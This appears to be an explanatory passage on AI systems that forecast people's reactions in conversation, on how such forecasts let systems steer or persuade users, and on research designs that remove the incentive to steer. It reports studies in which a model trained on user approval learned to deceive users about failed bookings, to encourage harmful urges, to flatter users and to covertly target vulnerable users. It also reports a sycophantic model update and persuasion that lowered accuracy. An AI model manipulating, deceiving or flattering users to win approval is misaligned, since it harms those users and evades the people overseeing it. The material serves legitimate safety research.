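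### Planning several turns ahead

A program that chooses each message for its immediate effect can miss messages that would help later. For example, asking what someone cares about may not make them more likely to donate right away, but it could make a later request more effective. A program can account for this by simulating how the conversation might continue over several turns.

The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which programs also use to play board games such as Go. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) describes how it works in a persuasive dialogue. The program starts from the current state of the conversation and follows promising moves through a tree of possible continuations. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds the possible next moves and simulates the rest of the dialogue. It scores the ending and uses that score to update its estimate of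 every move that led there. After many rounds, it makes the most promising move in the real conversation, waits for the answer and searches again.

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduces GDP-Zero, a version that needs no training. ChatGPT suggests the moves, writes the messages, plays the potential donor and estimates the chance of success. For that estimate, the program adds the question "Would you like to make a donation?" to the simulated conversation and has ChatGPT answer it several times as the donor.

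To decide which move to explore next, the program gives each one the score

Q(a) + c × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average estimated success after move a, N(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, ΣN is the total number of tries, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1. The program has tried an emotional appeal eight times, with an average estimated success of 0.6, and a direct request once, with an estimate of 0.4. The appeal scores 0.6 + 3/9 = 0.93 and the request scores 0.4 + 3/2 = 1.90, so the program tries the request again. If the new estimate is 0.2, the average for the request falls to 0.3. At the end of the search, the program picks the move it has tried most often and sends the best version of that move from the simulations.

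A Go program can compute exactly what the board will look like after a move, but a person could answer a message in many ways, and one unlikely simulated answer could distort the rest of the simulation. GDP-Zero therefore stores sequences of conversational moves instead of exact wording, and can write new messages and answers when it follows the same sequence again.

Yu and colleagues tested GDP-Zero on the PersuasionForGood donation task. With 50 simulations per reply, ChatGPT judged GDP-Zero's replies more persuasive in 59.3% of comparisons with replies it had written without planning. With five simulations, the figure was 50.7%, no better than chance. Planning with 50 simulations took more than 12 minutes per reply.

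ChatGPT was judging its own work, so the researchers also had people talk to the chatbots. The 40 people who talked to GDP-Zero gave an average donation probability of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the 35 who talked to plain ChatGPT. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. People rated GDP-Zero as significantly more convincing than plain ChatGPT. They also rated it as less manipulative, at 2.3 on a five-point scale compared with 3.0. A system can therefore choose every message for its expected effect without seeming pushy.

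This kind of planning selects messages that work on the simulated donor, but real donors may react differently. In the belief-tracing study described earlier, a program that only repeated its claim shifted an ordinary simulated listener's beliefs further than GPT-5's arguments did. Researchers have since tried to improve the simulation, as in the 2026 negotiating agent that tests each candidate message against a model of its opponent.

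### A direct test on people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reply selection works. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing people whose model argued for the position with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

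The forecaster was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so the model learned to predict the final effect from an unfinished exchange. They also had it predict what the participant would say next, whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the participant would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped stop the model from learning accidental patterns in the data.

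In the second and third experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to conversations with reply selection. After each message from these participants, a language model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second experiment or 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the one with the highest forecast. Because assignment was random, comparing these participants with the others shows how selecting replies by forecast affected people's views, even if the forecaster had learned some misleading correlations from archives.

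Two open Llama 3.1 models that the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation moved people by an average of 7.3 points without selection. Selection added 2.3 points, an increase of about a third. This raised the effect of the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as GPT-4o's.

With commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, selection added only 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8. It added 0.8 points in the third experiment and nothing in the second. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which leaves less to choose from. The gain in the charity example also shrinks when the drafts are similar.

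The candidates for each reply also all followed the same randomly assigned persuasion strategy, such as storytelling or presenting evidence. The researchers expect a system that could choose between strategies to gain more.

They also tried training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table compares this with selection.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
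|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies by forecast | +2.32 points | −2.22 percentage points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 percentage points |

Choosing replies by forecast made the models less accurate, apparently as a side effect, since nobody asked the forecaster to prefer false claims. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Replies chosen by forecast contained only about one extra factual claim per conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the extra claims probably explain only a small part of the gain. The forecaster must also have been responding to other qualities of the replies.

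The loss of accuracy was small here, but the program compared the drafts on persuasiveness alone, so it chose a less accurate draft whenever that draft was forecast to be more persuasive. A developer could have a second model check the facts first, though this might make the chosen draft less persuasive.

Participants were told in the consent form that they might talk to an AI model. But the models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and people learned this only afterwards. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the researchers doubt whether many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot in everyday life.

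### Training on users' approval

A system can also steer a conversation without forecasting if its developers train it on how people react. The selection of replies then happens during training instead of during the conversation.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on approval from users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

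The model began with almost no harmful behaviour, but learned some within a few rounds:

- **Therapy.** Users described urges to drink, gamble or steal, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model learned to give this encouragement.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The model learned to report a successful booking or to talk the user out of the trip.
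- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to do it.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, even an extreme one.

Not everyone who talks to a therapist wants encouragement to drink, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users welcoming it and the other 98% reacting normally. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sensible advice. It identified the 2% from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report that the targeting persisted when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

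Harm is hard to find when a model targets only a few users. If a model behaves badly with only 2% of users, an inspector who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no bad ones. The model that targeted a few users also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from making them, which is harder to detect.

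The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers designed situations in which harmful replies earned approval, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. They also found the effect in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too eager to please. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode shows that a model can become more agreeable than its developers intended when users' approval is part of its reward, though OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

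Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish between an incentive to influence people and an intent to do so. A system has an incentive if influencing people would increase its reward in training, whether or not it learns to do so. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will serve a goal. GDP-Zero has intent in this sense because it is designed to compare messages by their expected effect on the donor. It is harder to tell whether Williams and colleagues' model does. When they had it write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

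A system can have an incentive to influence people, or intend to, without its influence being harmful. Carroll and colleagues separate four questions: whether the system has an incentive, whether it has intent, whether people know it is trying to influence them, and whether the influence is harmful. A program that picks the calmest of eight replies is steering the conversation, but most people would object less if they were told.

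### Does predicting a reaction give the power to produce it?

If better forecasts always meant more influence, every advance in conversation forecasting would also make models better at manipulation. This worry has some support, since selecting replies by forecast made the Llama models considerably more persuasive. Carroll and colleagues also argue that a system that can easily influence people will often be rewarded for doing so. Even rewarding accurate forecasts, rather than persuasion, can favour steering.

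But influence doesn't require good forecasts. In the persuasion game described earlier, o3 persuaded people while asking almost nothing about them. Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 simulated replies, although it counts logical arguments and encouragement as techniques.

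Knowing more about someone doesn't always help much, either. The car sellers who received a list of the buyer's preferences got no better deals. In the 2025 political experiments, giving the models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.4 points to an average effect of 8.5.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with elite debaters, including four world champions. In the first experiment, the models moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write them. The study found that much of the models' advantage comes from how quickly they can supply information.

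The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. A tool showed them how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters learned to write longer replies with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed.

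This suggests that feedback about people's reactions adds less than the ability to write a lot quickly. The evidence about forecasting is only indirect, because nobody tested whether the coached debaters got better at predicting reactions. Each had only about 20 past conversations to learn from, and it is hard to tell from the change in one person's view which reply caused it. A direct test would measure how well the same models forecast reactions and how well they persuade, but nobody seems to have published one.

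Speed also affects how useful a forecast is. A debater who senses that an argument will fail to persuade still has to think of a better one while the other person waits. A program can write 12 replies and compare them, so it can benefit from forecasting skill too weak to help a person much. The people at risk from a weak forecaster are therefore those talking to a system that can write many different replies and choose among them at every turn. For the commercial models tested in 2025, choosing among replies added little to what they could already do.

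## Ways to build a forecaster that does not steer

Researchers have proposed four ways to remove a forecaster's incentive to steer: hiding some forecasts, making forecasters compete, training only on fixed records, and reporting a set of probabilities instead of one. Nobody appears to have tried any of these on live conversations, so the evidence consists of proofs and toy experiments.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

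Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study oracles, AI systems that can do nothing except answer questions. In one of their designs, the counterfactual oracle, a random draw decides whether to hide each answer. If the answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. If people see the answer, the forecaster gets zero whatever happens. The reward is

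R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the forecast, F is the outcome and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if it didn't.

In the worked example from the last few sections, the risk of an attack is 0.6 if nobody sees a forecast and 0.6 − 0.5p if people see a forecast of p. Suppose the forum hides the forecasts in 5% of threads. The expected Brier penalty is then

0.05 × [(p − 0.6)² + 0.24]

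This is lowest at p = 0.6. The threads in which people react don't count, so their reactions don't appear in the formula and the forecaster gains nothing by announcing 0.425. The guarantee holds only if the forecaster can't affect the random draw or the scoring system.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, explains that the method also works for a program that only predicts sequences, which is closer to a language model than one that maximizes a reward. Developers could train the model in the usual way on the hidden threads and leave the other threads out of training.

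On a live forum, the forecasts would have to stay hidden for the whole thread, because if Ana saw the third one, the fourth would no longer describe a conversation in which nobody had seen a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer stays hidden. A moderator who found no forecast on a tense thread would therefore have to do without one.

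Training would be slow. If 5% of threads end in an attack and the forum hides forecasts in 5% of threads, 10,000 threads provide only about 25 attacks to learn from. Rubi and Johannes mention this problem in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* and add that forecasts are likely to leak, since people who don't get an answer may ask again in different words. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that doesn't require hiding any real forecasts, because its answers go unread only in its planning model of the world. But its forecasts are then only as good as that model.

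The design can also fail if two companies use it on the same forum. Each forecaster learns from threads in which its own forecast stayed hidden, but readers of those threads usually saw the other company's forecast. In the worked example, each would learn to predict 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the other's forecast, and both would settle near 0.4. This is harmless in the example, but where any of several forecasts would come true if readers saw it, the two forecasters could settle on any of the stable ones. The companies could prevent this by hiding both forecasts in the same threads.

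### Does anyone want a forecast for a world without forecasts?

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the network predicted 6, and the company earned 7.8 when that forecast was public. The only correct public forecast would have been 10.5.

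Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the hidden-answer question, which asks what would happen if nobody read the forecast, is the wrong one to ask. Once people read the forecast, it no longer describes their situation, and they knew they would read it when they asked. If Ana reads 0.60 and calms down, her real risk is 0.30.

But a moderator deciding whether to step in wants to know what will happen if nobody does anything. The forum could also word the forecast so it stays true after people read it: "Without a warning, about 60% of threads like this end in an attack." This doesn't tell Ana her own risk now that she has seen the warning. For that, she would need a forecast that accounts for her reaction.

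The gap between the two forecasts can grow as people get used to a forecaster. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeated a choice task over five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's way of predicting never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants moved towards its predictions. A company that scored its forecaster on such choices would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had improved. Scoring only hidden forecasts would avoid most of this error, though some could remain if people carried their new habits into the hidden cases.

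### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps the forecasts visible and changes the scoring. Two or more forecasters estimate what will happen after each possible reply, and each one's score depends on how much it beats the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters

Here s is an ordinary proper score for the forecast about the reply that was actually sent. The forecasters' scores always add up to zero, so one can gain only if another loses.

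In the earlier example, one forecaster improved its score by steering Ana from a detailed argument, which had a 50% chance of persuading Ben, to a reminder, which had a 25% chance. Suppose Ana now consults two forecasters. She takes the higher of their two forecasts for each reply, then sends the reply with the highest result. Both forecasters correctly give the reminder a 25% chance.

| Forecasts for the argument | Reply Ana sends | Expected Brier scores | Result |
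|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.50 | Argument | 0.25 and 0.25 | Tie |
| One says 0.20, the other 0.50 | Argument | 0.34 and 0.25 | The honest one wins by 0.09 |
| Both say 0.20 | Reminder | 0.1875 and 0.1875 | Tie |

If both forecasters give the argument a falsely low forecast, their Brier scores improve equally and neither outscores the other. Either one could then beat the other by 0.09 by switching to the honest forecast, because Ana would send the argument and the other forecaster would be wrong about it. Colluding doesn't help them either, because their scores always add up to zero.

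Hudson proves that when two forecasters are scored by a zero-sum rule and neither could gain by changing its own forecasts, the reader picks the best option and both forecasts for that option are honest. Forecasts for the options not chosen may still be wrong. A reader who wants those to be honest too can sometimes choose at random among the options she would be willing to take. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can give this guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

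Hudson tested the idea in the toy setting described earlier, where a network learned to manipulate a simulated decision maker. With zero-sum training, the network kept getting more accurate about all eight actions, and the decision maker's results kept improving. Training the network against an identical copy worked about as well as training it against a slightly different version, made by randomly switching off parts of the network. In a second test, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two different versions undid the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the incentive did.

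A live system could run two models, or one model twice with different parts switched off. After each conversation, it would compare the two forecasts for the reply Ana sent. Hudson shows that the reader can find the best of many possible replies by repeatedly splitting the list in half and comparing the halves, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 replies.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the true probabilities. Suppose one forecaster has better information about Ben and correctly estimates that the reminder has a 45% chance, while its rival estimates only 10%. Both correctly give the argument a 50% chance. If the better-informed forecaster reports its true estimates, Ana sends the argument and the two tie. If it reports 51% for the reminder, Ana sends that instead. The forecaster then beats its rival by about 0.12, but Ana's chance of success falls from 50% to 45%. Hudson's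 tests with two different versions of a network suggest that small differences in knowledge may not matter much, but they don't rule out this kind of manipulation.

Hudson's result also covers forecasts for separate replies rather than one public forecast for the whole conversation. On the forum where forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would both come true, two forecasters would tie whether they both gave 0.2 or both gave 0.8. Competition gives them no reason to prefer the forecast that leads to more attacks, but it doesn't rule that forecast out.

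### The Scientist AI Predictor

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this AI could make forecasts as if it didn't exist or had no effect on anything. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design in which the forecasting part, the Predictor, can also estimate the effects of its own forecasts.

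The Predictor learns from a fixed collection of records, D. Its training error is zero only if its forecasts match the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x, D)

Developers may not reward a version of the Predictor or choose it over another because of what happened after people used its forecasts. This rules out testing several versions on live conversations and keeping the one with the best score. Developers can add the outcomes of live conversations to the records for a later model, but only as descriptions of what happened.

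The records also separate claims from facts. When Ben tells Ana that everybody in town knows when the bridge opened, the record contains only the fact that Ben wrote this at a certain time and place. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Separating claims from facts should make it less likely to imitate the people in its data or agree with its users. It would treat a user's remark that a thread is about to turn nasty as evidence about the thread, without having to adopt that view.

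On a live forum, ordinary software around the Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, would decide what to show. It would look for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(attack | conversation, do(forecast = q))

The term "do" means that the system sets the forecast to q, so q gives the Predictor no new information about the conversation itself. In the worked example, the answer is 0.4. If several forecasts would come true, the Scaffold chooses between them using written rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. This is still steering, but people wrote the rules and can inspect them.

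The Scaffold can also withhold a forecast. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm with and without the forecast, and shows nothing if the increase reaches a set limit. For example, if a warning would raise the risk of an attack from 40% to 60%, the log-odds would rise by 0.81. With a limit of 0.5, the forum would not show the warning.

Training a model on old records doesn't guarantee how it will behave once people read its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes point out that if no forecast in the data affected its outcome, a model could fit the data equally well whether it learned to ignore the influence of its own forecasts or to account for it. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding simple, constructed cases in which a forecast changes the outcome, so that the Predictor learns to treat its forecasts as causes.

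### What the safety bound covers

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the Scaffold's checks, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount. The limit is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialized Predictors were sorted, before any training, into groups with similar training error, R would be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

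The proof is simple algebra, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, so it doesn't directly favor dangerous effects. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors often share a cause. If one flaw, such as missing sarcasm, led to all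 10,000 mistakes, as many as one Predictor in 100 could make them all.

The bound doesn't cover ordinary errors, such as a false warning that starts an argument between Ana and Ben. It also depends on a perfectly trained Predictor being safe behind the Scaffold's checks, and developers would have to show this for each use. Many forecasts that are each acceptable could still add up to a large effect.

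The design is some way from a working system. Bengio and colleagues specify what the records must look like but give no complete method for producing them. Their Predictor doesn't start from an existing language model, although they suggest that fine-tuning one on such records would be a useful test. They also state that someone could use the Predictor as part of a system that pursues goals, and that their guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse.

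### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. He worries that a forecaster could choose between several forecasts that would each come true if reported. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Reporting 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that number the true probability, so the forecaster's choice among them would help decide the company's future.

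Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities, C, chosen by a fixed rule. The set has to satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

where f(C′) is the probability of success after people act on the set C′. The investors might ignore part of the answer and act only on the rest. The condition requires C to contain every probability that could result from this, and no others. Simply requiring that f(C) fall inside C wouldn't be enough, because the sets {0.1} and {0.9} would both qualify and the forecaster would have to choose again. With the stronger condition, a smallest set always exists, and the forecaster reports that one.

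To find the smallest set, the program starts with the probability of the outcome without a forecast, works out how people would react to that number, and adds the resulting probability to the set. It repeats this for every part of the growing set. In Heitzig's detailed version of the startup example, the chance of success without a forecast is 0.4. The smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because reactions that start from 0.4 lead down towards 0.1. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that must include each individual forecast that would come true. This rule gives a range from 0.10 to 0.90, which tells the founder much less.

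A forum would probably want a continuous range instead of scattered points. Heitzig shows that this range runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-fulfilling forecast reached by announcing each resulting probability in turn. This holds if a higher forecast never lowers the probability and people never react more strongly to a range than to the individual numbers in it. On the forum where forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would all come true, suppose the risk without a forecast is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would lower the risk to 0.35, announcing 0.35 would lower it to 0.275, and the next step would reach 0.2. The forum would therefore report "20% to 40%". If the risk without a forecast were 0.6, it would report "60% to 80%".

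The rule can also give a vague answer when a precise one exists. In the worked example where warnings calm people down, 40% is the only correct public forecast. But the smallest range that satisfies the rule, under the same assumption about how people react to ranges, is 30% to 60%. A moderator who acts above 50% couldn't tell from that range whether to act. For systems that block harmful outputs, Heitzig suggests a third option, deferring the decision when the range is too wide.

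The biggest practical problem is estimating how people would react to forecasts they have never seen. Even if a forum used only multiples of 10%, there would be 66 possible ranges, and each thread provides evidence about only the one its readers saw. Heitzig leaves this problem open but proposes training a network to predict these reactions and using a separate search to find the answer. Training must not reward the network based on which answer the search finds, or the incentive to steer could return.

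People still have to decide whether to use the smallest set or the even-handed one, and whether to require a continuous range. But they can decide once, in advance, without knowing which conversations their choices will affect. Heitzig suggests that the Scientist AI's Scaffold could use the same rule instead of choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

### How the designs compare

The table shows what each design does about the three ways a forecast can affect its conversation.

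| Design | People read the forecast | Developers train on outcomes it influenced | A program uses it to choose replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring hidden forecasts | People still react, and the number describes what happens without a forecast | Prevented, if hidden forecasts don't leak | Not prevented |
| Competing forecasters | People still react, but misleading them about a reply doesn't pay if the forecasters know the same things | Allowed, with much less incentive to steer | Not prevented |
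| Scientist AI Predictor | People still react, and the Scaffold can withhold harmful forecasts | No live scores, though later models may learn from records of the outcomes | Not prevented, though the Scaffold can block replies it predicts are harmful |
| Sets of probabilities | People still react, but the forecaster can't choose which forecast comes true | Depends on how developers train the network that predicts reactions | Not prevented |

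A forum could combine these designs, for example by training the forecaster on hidden threads and using Heitzig's rule to decide what to show in the others. But no combination would stop an operator from using honest forecasts to select replies.

The charity's chatbot needs an honest estimate for each draft when it chooses among eight messages, and Hudson's method is designed to help a reader find the best option. More honest forecasts can therefore make this kind of steering more effective.

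### Limiting how people use forecasts

One safeguard is to keep the forecaster separate from the chatbot that writes the replies. The forecaster would read only messages already sent, and the chatbot would never receive its forecasts. A moderator could still use the forecasts to see that a thread was getting tense, but the chatbot couldn't use them to choose between drafts.

This would also rule out some helpful uses, such as ConvoWizard's feedback on drafts and the crisis-line system's search for pivotal moments. A service could allow these uses but limit who gets which forecasts. It could, for instance, let people check their own drafts for hostility but refuse to estimate whether a particular customer will agree to buy something. Bengio and colleagues require written, inspectable rules for the Scaffold's choices, and an operator could publish similar rules for choosing replies.

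The service can also limit what the forecaster tells people. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can give only answers from a short list that its developers consider safe. A forecaster that can report only "low", "medium" or "high" has less room to manipulate readers than one that writes an explanation. But even a one-word forecast can come true because people believe it.

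Logs would make it easier to catch an operator who breaks the rules. Choosing among eight drafts at each of ten turns would leave 80 forecast requests in the logs, in groups of eight that differ only in the last message. If the operator also had to keep the unsent drafts, an auditor could check how often it sent the one with the highest forecast. An operator choosing at random would send that draft about one time in eight, so a rate of 90% would be strong evidence of selection. But the logs would contain private conversations, so the service would need strict rules on who could read them and how long to keep them.

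An operator can avoid all of these limits by running an open model on its own computers to write drafts, forecast their effects and send the best one. The other person sees only the chosen message, so an auditor would need access to the operator's system to find out how it was chosen.
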